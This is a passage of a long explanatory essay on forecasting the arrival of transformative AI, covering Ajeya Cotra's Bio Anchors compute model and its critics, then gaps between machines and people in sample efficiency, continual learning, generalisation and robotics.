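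Cotra described H as her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A year contains about 30 million seconds, so H alone can change the answer by a factor of more than 10⁷. Her median estimates therefore run from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. Alexander's summary gives a lower range, 10³⁰ to 10³⁶.

She thought that models with short horizons could probably do a lot of useful work. For example, she described automating customer service calls by training a language model on internet text, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally through reinforcement learning based on people's ratings. Two years later OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. But she thought that some human abilities might be hard to learn from quick feedback, because natural selection had shaped them over generations lasting many years.

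The other anchors use different biological quantities. The table gives Cotra's own figures for the neural network anchors. The remaining figures and the weights come from Alexander's summary. Ahuja and Schmidt report the same figure and weight for the evolution anchor.

| Anchor | What training has to match | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
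| Neural network | Training a brain-sized model with the methods of 2020 | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ | 20% short horizon, 30% medium, 15% long |
| Genome | Training a model with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation by every nervous system in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra left the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

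The genome anchor is the hardest to defend. Cotra reasoned that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, and that engineers might search through compact programs in a similar way. Alexander objects that most of the genome has little to do with intelligence, and that a Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours. AI developers also currently train the large network directly instead of looking for a short program that would grow into one.

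According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. This can still produce a fairly narrow range of dates because the computation available to developers grows exponentially.

### From FLOP to a year

Cotra expected the price of computation, about one dollar for 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, to halve every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of a large country's GDP. At 2020 prices, 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion, over a hundred times the world's annual output, so no anchor near the middle of her range was affordable without decades of progress.

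The three trends can be combined into one quantity, effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the waiting time is

years = log(needed / available) / log(yearly growth)

OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose that a transformative model would need 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so that effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹¹. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a second review of Cotra's work, says she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which would take about 20 years. It also gives a newer estimate of 10.7-fold a year from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. At that rate, the same growth would take about 11 years.

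The formula also shows that some of the biology has little effect on the predicted date. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, the wait would be only five years longer at the slower growth rate and three years longer at the faster one. Confusing the two growth rates would cause a larger error.

In Cotra's model, growth slows over time because companies cannot keep increasing their spending faster than the economy grows. After 2025, her rates for hardware, algorithms and spending combine to give growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Once spending reaches its limit, it can grow only with GDP, and the combined rate falls to about 1.8-fold. This slowdown helps explain why her median was 2052 rather than 2040. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. Rose Hadshar explains in an account for the Forecasting Research Institute that these are, strictly,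 probabilities that the necessary computation would be attainable. Developers could have enough computation and still lack suitable data, or they could first find a method that needs less computation.

### Training runs have passed the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to grow up and learn a profession, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only about three times the computation used to train GPT-3.

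Developers have since trained models with far more computation than the estimate for a human lifetime. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 times the lifetime estimate. The model writes fluently and can state more facts than any person, but it cannot do most of the work of a competent adult. A lifetime's worth of computation is therefore not enough for AGI with the methods developers used.

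The estimate of the brain's speed could partly explain the failure. Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives lifetime totals between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 falls short of the top of that range. If the computation used in the largest training runs has grown since GPT-3 at Epoch's estimated rate of 3.6-fold a year, those runs now use several times 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the top figure. Only the much higher estimates of the brain's speed would still put a lifetime's computation above what the largest runs use.

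A more likely explanation is that evolution has already shaped a child's brain, including its structure, instincts and way of learning, while developers start with random weights. A child also learns by acting in the world and seeing what happens. Language models get much of their training by predicting text that people wrote, and current algorithms need vastly more language than a child hears.

The lifetime anchor is still useful for judging what better algorithms could do. If somebody found a way for machines to learn as efficiently as a child does, existing data centres would probably have enough computing power to use it, and AGI could follow quickly. But the anchor doesn't indicate when anyone will find such a method. Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the weight and moved probability away from the lowest FLOP figures in her range, and the past six years support both choices.

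### Does the brain's computation tell us anything about a machine's?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued that Cotra's whole method was mistaken. Alexander's first review quotes his argument at length. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky says they will also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more useful only because people know less about how they use it.

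Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if four conditions held: AI systems improved reliably as they used more power; they were mastering vision and speech just as their power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's; they had shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use; and no better measure was available. He thought computation came close to meeting these conditions but power consumption did not.

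Karnofsky has an answer to the comparison with watts. Larger training runs have continued to produce better models since 2021, which is a good reason to track computation. But this shows only that more computation helps, not that a machine becomes generally intelligent when it uses as much as a brain does. Karnofsky himself used Bio Anchors to judge which dates would be surprising, not to find the most likely one.

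Yudkowsky's other main objection was that AI advances through new kinds of methods, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent. If algorithms simply became twice as efficient every two or three years, a program using 2006 methods should be able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used, which he thought was plainly false.

A comparison of chess programs by Paul Christiano, also quoted by Alexander, shows why the rate is hard to define. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the same victory more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have mattered much more. But to play at the level of 2015, the old programs would need so much more computation that better hardware could hardly make up for it, and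 by that measure software mattered more. The value of a new algorithm therefore depends on the level of performance one wants. A new method may save little computation at a level that old methods could already reach, and still be the only practical way to go further.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with Open Philanthropy, defended the focus on computation on different grounds, arguing that researchers tend to discover new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment. If so, a forecast based on hardware already accounts for many breakthroughs that nobody can name yet. The history of deep learning fits this fairly well, since neural networks existed for decades before computers were fast enough to show what they could do. It is less clear that the pattern will hold for an ability that present methods lack.

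Yudkowsky also expected AGI earlier than Cotra did. He thought evolution shows how much computation it takes to find intelligence by blind chance, and childhood shows how much it takes once an efficient learner exists. As researchers learn more, the requirement should fall from the evolution figure towards the lifetime figure. One possible objection, which he considered himself, is that a new method could need more computation than the old one. Deep learning needed more than any method Moravec had in mind, which made Moravec's date far too early.

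Events have not yet settled the argument. In his 2026 review, Alexander notes that the methods of 2020 have mostly continued to scale and that no completely new paradigm has replaced them. Yudkowsky had suspected that models like GPT-3 would not get much more capable than GPT-3 itself. Progress since then counts against him, although developers have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning. Alexander still thinks Yudkowsky was basically right that AGI would come well before 2050, but that judgement is premature, because nobody can tell who was closer until AGI arrives.

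### The error in Cotra's model

According to Alexander's 2026 review, Cotra did well on most of what she tried to predict. She expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, and her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Epoch estimates 3.0 times.

The review uses the figure 3.6 for two different quantities. One is the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra expected, and the other is Epoch's estimate of the yearly growth in training computation, excluding better algorithms. Dividing Cotra's 3.6 by her 1.3 for algorithms implies that she expected computation to grow about 2.8-fold a year. In the earlier example, correcting only the rate for algorithms raises total growth to 2.8 × 3.0, or 8.3-fold a year, and shortens the wait from 20 years to 12. Correcting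 the growth in computation as well shortens the wait by only about one more year.

Cotra had said that her treatment of algorithmic progress was the weakest part of her work. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote. She relied mainly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's 2020 study of programs that classify photographs. By 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computation to match the performance of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The computation required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a lower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work directly on improving it, as they could with performance on a narrow, well-defined test.

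Her caution accounts for only about a third of the error in the rate. The study's unadjusted figure of 1.7 is still far below 3.0. Alexander attributes this gap to the fact that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, for which researchers had already found most of the large savings. Algorithms improved faster on the hardest tasks, where more savings remained. This agrees with Christiano's comparison of chess programs, in which new software made a far larger difference at the 2015 level than at the 1995 level.

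The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had noticed part of the problem years earlier. His main criticism was that Cotra's report depended almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computing) would continue. If it continues for long enough, developers can afford almost any amount of computation, so the details of the anchors hardly matter. He added in passing that her forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about classifying images.

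Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong to focus on Moore's law, because AGI now seems likely to arrive before that trend matters much. But he credits nostalgebraist with seeing that a complicated model can depend mostly on one or two numbers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* likewise observes that Cotra spent most of her time on the computation required and relatively little on the growth rates. The growth rates had more influence on the date than the biological estimates did.

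Alexander had missed this in his own test in 2022. He changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes had little effect. But the faster algorithms made the date earlier, while the changes to spending, growth and hardware prices made it later. Changing one number at a time would have shown how much each one mattered.

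Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the related criticism that Cotra had entered the rates of progress as single values, though she was very unsure of them. If she had used ranges, her model would have put more probability on early dates. The model gave only about a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

### Newer versions of the model

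In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 the year before. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Alexander says the new date of around 2030 "matches the current vibes", but that match is weak evidence that the date is right. Crox corrected the model after seeing how fast effective compute had grown, so the corrected model did not predict that growth. Many of the forecasters who give similar dates have been watching the same trends. The better growth rates also don't test the other half of the calculation, which is how much computation would be enough for AGI. Nobody has trained an AGI, so that figure is unknown and the 2030 estimate remains an untested forecast.

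Some of Cotra's estimates can soon be tested. Effective compute would reach 10³¹ FLOP in about 2028 if it started at 10²³ in 2020 and grew 10.7-fold a year. If AI is not transforming the economy soon after that, Cotra's short-horizon estimate of 10³¹, the lowest of the neural network figures, was probably too low. The same growth would reach 10³⁴ in about 2031 and 10³⁸ in about 2035, provided that companies could keep increasing their spending for that long.

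Alexander also uses METR's time horizons to judge between the anchors. AI systems can now do many tasks that take people hours, so he rules out the idea that AGI needs a horizon of only seconds, and he thinks a horizon of years is unlikely to be necessary. This confuses METR's horizon, which is the length of task a finished model can complete, with Cotra's, which is how long a model has to wait for feedback during training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, and then by practising on tasks with fairly quick feedback, can now complete work that takes people hours. If anything, this suggests that training with short horizons can produce more capable models than Cotra feared.

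### Evolution as proof that search can work

Evolution offers a stronger argument about whether AGI is feasible than about when it will arrive. Natural selection had no plan or theory of intelligence, yet it eventually produced human brains by preserving variations that led to more offspring. Intelligence can therefore come from a search that isn't guided by an understanding of intelligence. Training a neural network is also a kind of search, so it might produce intelligence in the same way.

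Cotra estimated that this search took 10⁴¹ FLOP by multiplying three numbers. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds, and she estimated that around 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one performed 10⁴ FLOP/s, about as much as a tiny worm. Alexander's 2026 review gives the total as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Ahuja and Schmidt attribute that number to a separate calculation by Ege Erdil, who treated the whole Earth as a computer running on sunlight and calculated how much computation that energy could power.

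The 10⁴¹ figure may be far more than engineers would need. Each animal's life provides natural selection with little information beyond whether it survived and reproduced, and most of the time selection was not for intelligence. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates how to adjust every parameter after each batch of examples. For this reason, Hobbhahn would cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

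The figure, however, includes only the animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating bodies, food, predators and habitats, an objection raised by both Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running a world like that of the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a simulation like those used to model the Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are tiny compared with the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimated for the nervous systems.

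But neither simulation could hold 10²¹ animals that move, eat and compete. If every animal needed its own Minecraft world, the worlds would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, fifty million times Cotra's total. That is much too high, because many animals could share a world, but it shows that the environment could take either almost no computation or far more than the brains. One blogger estimated that simulating every atom would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Nobody knows how detailed the world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

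Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different difficulty in a 2012 paper. People can only ask how intelligence evolved if they live on a planet where it did. Whether evolution produces intelligent life on half of all suitable planets or on only one in a trillion, everyone who asks the question will look back on a history in which evolution succeeded. Its success on Earth is therefore poor evidence that it was likely to succeed, and a repeat of the same process might well fail.

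This could make the evolution anchor much too low. If a search has a one in a million chance of success, engineers would need to run it about a million times on average, which raises the estimate from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴⁷. Erdil estimated that the correction was at most about this large, even though he used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which only one planet in 10²⁰ produces an expanding civilisation. The correction is much smaller than 10²⁰ because one long search is more likely to succeed than many short ones. If success requires six very unlikely steps in a row, making the search ten times longer raises a small chance of success by a factor of about 10⁶.

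Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model, the unlikely steps should be spread fairly evenly through the history of life, which puts the most recent one around 300 million years ago. If the abilities that set humans apart evolved within the last 10 million years, they probably did not depend on a very unlikely step. This conclusion depends on Hanson's model, which nobody can test against the history of life on another planet.

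Other animals provide better evidence, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. Octopuses and crows evolved their problem-solving abilities separately from our ancestors. The selection effect cannot explain this, because people would be here to ask the question even if octopuses and crows could not solve problems. That level of intelligence seems to evolve fairly readily once animals have complex nervous systems. Language and abstract science appeared only in the human line, so there is no similar evidence about how much luck that last step required.

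## What can people and animals learn and do that machines still cannot?

A powerful enough computer is of little use if current methods cannot give it the right abilities. Critics of near-term forecasts point out that people learn from far less data than machines do, keep learning all their lives, cope better with unfamiliar situations, and handle objects more skillfully than any robot. In 2026 machines still trailed people in all four respects, but some gaps were closing much faster than others, and a machine could do a great deal of office work without closing every gap.

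### Learning from little data

A learner's sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill. Children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, which comes to less than 100 million by the age of 13. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is equivalent to roughly 25 trillion words:

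25 × 10¹² words ÷ 10⁸ words = 250,000

The model was trained on about 250,000 times as many words as a child hears. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 190,000 years to read them all. Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude for earlier models, but it is now more than five.

The ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because the DeepSeek model also learned programming, several languages and far more facts than any child knows. A fairer test gives a machine about as many words as a child hears and measures what it learns. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, does this by limiting training text to 10 million or 100 million words.

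Language models can learn grammar without trillions of words of text. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some models trained on 100 million words could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights. The same models did worse than both Llama and people on tests of language understanding. They also could not reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Earlier research suggests that models develop the circuits for in-context learning only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

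Language models trained on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, have more obvious weaknesses. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two new models with eight of the best from other teams as of September 2026. The ten models scored between 67% and 73% on a grammar test where guessing would get 50%. They scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would get 37.5%. They were also poor at keeping track of objects, such as a key that someone has moved from a drawer to a box.

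Children have an advantage over language models because they can see and pick up the objects they hear about. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that comparisons based on words ignore most of a child's data. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerves. At his allowance of two bytes per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens come to 6.6 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has taken in over 15 times as much data as the model. But most of the child's visual data contains little new information, because one moment's view is usually almost identical to the last, and blind children learn to talk fluently without it.

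### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Another reply is that evolution gives children a head start equivalent to a model's pretraining. Anthony Zador, one of the NeuroAI researchers, makes a version of this argument in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). He points out that spiders are born ready to hunt and colts walk within hours of birth. Much of what animals do must therefore come from their genes. An artificial network has to acquire in training both what an animal inherits and what it learns, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name for the process as "supervised learning".

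The comparison with pretraining cannot be literal, however. A pretrained network passes on its weights, and Zador shows that the human genome is far too small to store the brain's wiring. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Recording the target of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is less than a gigabyte. A full description of the brain's wiring would take about 600,000 times as many bits, so the genome could not hold it even if it held nothing else. Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which.

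Compact rules can still produce useful abilities. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues in Zador's group trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and a much smaller one, the "genome", to generate its weights. The genome received labels for two neurons and predicted the strength of the connection between them. When the genome was 322 times smaller than the full network, the generated network recognised 94% of the digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. When the genome was more than a thousand times smaller, the generated network recognised 79%.

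But the generated networks did not learn faster. In a harder test with colour photographs, they started ahead but then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that level through ordinary training. A network with a genome for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random network. Inherited knowledge may explain abilities that animals have at birth, such as a foal's ability to walk, but these experiments give little evidence that it explains why children learn so quickly.

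Evolution might have produced a better way of learning as well as useful knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues did not test this, because their networks all used the standard learning method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, gave a reason to believe it in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Evolution prepared animals for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, but it had no time to prepare people for algebra or programming, which they still learn from comparatively few examples. This suggests that people's general method of learning is better than a machine's.

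If so, the bottleneck is mildly encouraging for AI developers. A child inherits less than a gigabyte of genetic information, about a thousandth of the space that DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion weights would take up at half a byte each. Developers may therefore be missing something fairly compact, as Cotra's genome anchor assumes, although even a short program can take a very long time to find.

### Is the data gap closing?

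Researchers have recently made models learn much more from the same amount of text by spending more computation on it. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) limited the training data to 100 million tokens. They trained networks in repeated cycles, saved a copy after each cycle, and taught most copies partly to imitate the previous one. They then combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the copies that helped most on text kept out of training. The combination predicted new text as well as a standard small model trained on 12.9 times as much data.

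Nobody has shown that the same gain applies to the largest models. If it did, the ratio would fall from 250,000 to about 19,000. The method also went through the same text 960 times in total, which no child does. Sample efficiency is improving, but the known gains would close only about one of the five orders of magnitude in the gap.

Where data are plentiful, AI does not need to learn as efficiently as a child to do economically valuable work. A company can train a model once, at great expense, and run millions of copies. In programming and mathematics, it can also generate practice problems and check answers automatically.

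*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most jobs offer little recorded data for AI to learn from. Few recordings of psychotherapy sessions or business negotiations exist because both happen in private, and a factory may use a machine that hardly anyone has filmed. The post also compares AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, with professional players. AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. That is over 2,500 times as much practice as a person would get by playing 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which adds up to 23 years of continuous play.

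AlphaStar (2019) began with no knowledge of anything except StarCraft. A modern language model trained to negotiate has already learned a great deal about negotiation and people from text. It may still need thousands of recorded negotiations, depending on how much of that knowledge carries over. Poor sample efficiency is a serious obstacle to AGI mainly if models also generalise badly.

### Learning on the job

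Employees get better at a job by doing it. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training, so mistakes in one conversation don't change the network used in the next. Continual learning would let a system learn from experience after training without losing earlier skills.

Developers could keep updating the weights, but new learning tends to overwrite old. Suppose a tiny network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights equal to 1. Now it has to learn to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The second weight has no effect on that answer, so training only raises the first weight, to 3. The network gets the new task right but now answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would work for both tasks, but training would lower the second weight only if the old example were mixed in with the new one.

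When a neural network learns something new, it can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a network that had learned sums involving the number 1 quickly forgot them while learning sums involving 2. The same thing happens in large models, even though they have billions of weights, because most of those weights contribute to many skills at once. Brains seem to limit this forgetting by storing new experiences in the hippocampus and replaying them, often during sleep, while the cortex learns more slowly.

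In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured how much language models forget when they learn new facts, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught a model new facts by updating all its weights, and its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. They then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. It learned the facts equally well, and its score fell by 11%. This is a big improvement, but a system that learned on the job would need many updates. If each cut the score by another 11%, less than a third of the original score would remain after ten.

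Yang and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their small BabyLM models. Training a model to use one kind of information could damage its ordinary language skills. They therefore trained it to keep its earlier predictions on ordinary text while it learned, and the overall score rose slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25. (Most of the research was the work of an AI system, Qiushi Engine, according to the team that built it.)

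### What context and notes can replace

Most AI products in 2026 avoid the problem by not updating the model's weights. They put what the model needs to know about a job into its context window, the text it can consider at once. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A child takes between six weeks and four and a half months to hear that many words.

Long contexts take a lot of computation. The original transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek's model compresses the record of earlier text and, in some layers, uses only selected parts of it. With a full context window, it needs 27% as much computation for each new token as the company's previous model.

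A system can also write notes to a file and search them later. With notes and a long context, an AI agent can work on a programming project for hours and resume it the next day. But instructions are often a poor substitute for practice. In a June 2025 essay, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

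Some companies update a model's weights from everyday use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that it released new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day, trained on whether programmers had accepted the previous version's suggestions. Its users provide hundreds of millions of clear judgements a day, each within seconds. By contrast, a lawyer may wait months to find out whether advice was good, and may never know for certain. DeepSeek still lists online learning, in which a model learns continuously from new data, as future work.

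Workarounds are improving faster than continual learning itself. Companies also retrain their models every few months and can give every copy what the new version has learned, which no employer can do with its staff. That may be enough for jobs made up of short, well-documented tasks, but it is less likely to be enough for work that depends on months of private experience, such as managing a difficult client or running a laboratory. To do most cognitive work, an AI system would probably need continual learning or much better workarounds than those of 2026.

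### Coping with the unfamiliar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at generalising, or doing well in situations that differ from those in training. In one of his early experiments, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied the other digits but still put 0 at the end. A person would guess from the same examples that the rule was to copy every digit. The network had learned each output digit separately, and the last one had always been 0 in training.

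Today's models can copy odd numbers because their training data includes plenty of them. Marcus thinks more data only widens the range of inputs models can handle, and that they still fail in strange ways far enough outside it. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, but language models improved enormously over the next four years. Some of that improvement came from letting models write and run programs, which follow explicit rules, and in July 2025 Marcus claimed this as a vindication. He has a point that such combinations are useful, but AI companies added these tools while continuing to scale neural networks, so the tools' success is not evidence that AGI is far away.

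LeCun thinks language models lack a "world model", an internal model of how things behave that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. He set out an alternative in 2022 and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on it. His systems predict a simplified description of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel. *V-JEPA 2*, which his group at Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new places, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* claims that AI cannot learn from video in anything like the way LLMs learn from text. V-JEPA 2's results weaken that claim, though moving objects around a table requires much less understanding than making sense of an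 ordinary street.

LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each token has an independent probability e of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error is one in a thousand at each token, the formula gives a 10,000-token answer about a one in 22,000 chance of being correct. Yet models now regularly reach correct answers after reasoning for tens of thousands of tokens. The formula does not allow for a model correcting its mistakes, which reinforcement learning has taught models to do fairly often.

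In November 2025, Sutskever said that models do very well on tests but make basic mistakes in ordinary use. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours, does nearly as well, and is likely to have the better career. He suggested that companies train models too much like the first student, partly because they design the training with tests in mind. He thought that scaling alone would not fix this, and he expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person.

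Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work on Tesla's self-driving software, made a similar criticism in October 2025. He told Patel that AGI was about a decade away and that models lacked continual learning, among other things. He had just written nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, and had found that coding agents were little help with it. They kept treating his unusual code as if it worked like the more common code in their training data.

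Karpathy's experience changed quickly. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing most of his code himself in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. In March he reported that an agent left to experiment on nanochat for about two days had found about 20 improvements, which together cut one measure of training time by 11%. One programmer's experience is weak evidence in general, but Karpathy had earlier used nanochat as an example of what agents could not handle.

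### Are scaling and reinforcement learning closing the gap?

The main reply to these critics is that a model with broad enough training will find few situations completely new, and that reinforcement learning teaches ways of working that carry over from one problem to another. New mathematics problems provide a fairly clean test, because nobody can have included the answers in training. In March 2025, researchers gave several leading models the problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Most scored below 5%, and a newer Google model scored about 24%. The gold-medal results at the harder international contest came only four months later. Both sets of problems were new, but they were of a familiar kind. (ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, belongs with the other tests in the next section.)

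The Effective Altruism Forum post is much more pessimistic, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Its reasons include the claims that scaling hardly improves generalisation and that LLMs have never had a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. There was already a counterexample to the second claim when the post was published. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs and a computer tests the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

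AlphaEvolve's discovery shows that the post's claim was too sweeping, and a probability below one in a thousand needs much stronger support than that claim. The discovery does not show that models have good scientific judgement, because AlphaEvolve tried a huge number of candidates and had an automatic way to rank them.

As in METR's tests, the gap in generalisation seems to be closing faster where a computer can check the answer than where success depends on judgement. This gap matters most of the four for AGI that does cognitive work, because a company can benefit from a system that handles the usual cases and passes the unusual ones to a person, but a system that replaces the person has to handle the unusual cases too, or at least recognise when it cannot.

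### Sensing and moving

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In a passage that Zador quotes, Moravec attributes it to evolution, because perception and movement draw on a billion years of experience, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People find walking easier than reasoning because they are far better at it.

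Evolution is probably only part of the explanation. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old, yet machines became good at recognising photographs several years before they could write a decent essay. The supply of data fits this order better, since the internet has long contained billions of pictures and captions but very little information about how hard fingers press when they tie a shoelace. The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls this a "100,000-year data gap", because he estimated that a person would need that long to read a language model's training text. Robots also have to act in real time, and a wrong movement can break something.

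Zador wrote in 2019 that nobody could build a machine to load a dishwasher, and that AI was far from the intelligence of a mouse. He expected that once machines matched a mouse, human intelligence would be only a small step further. Language models have since learned to write and do advanced mathematics without matching a mouse at moving around. Those abilities evidently do not require animal-like skills first, although others may.

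General-purpose robots have improved, but mostly in demonstrations and narrow jobs. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. After training in about 100 places, it did nearly as well as one trained in the test home. In November the company reported that a later system had made espresso for 13 hours. The same month, another start-up, Figure, said its humanoid robots had helped build more than 30,000 cars at a BMW factory over 11 months by picking up metal parts and placing them for welding. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was not yet doing a significant amount of work in its factories.

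Better software might not be enough for household robots. When the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern tried 1X's humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. A person was controlling it remotely, so a lack of intelligence cannot have been the main problem. Human hands have thousands of touch sensors and are strong, soft and quick, and no affordable machine has all these qualities.

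Driverless cars are further along than household robots. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. According to its own figures, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025 and had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Driving is much simpler than housework because a car only has to steer, speed up and brake, and it should avoid touching anything.

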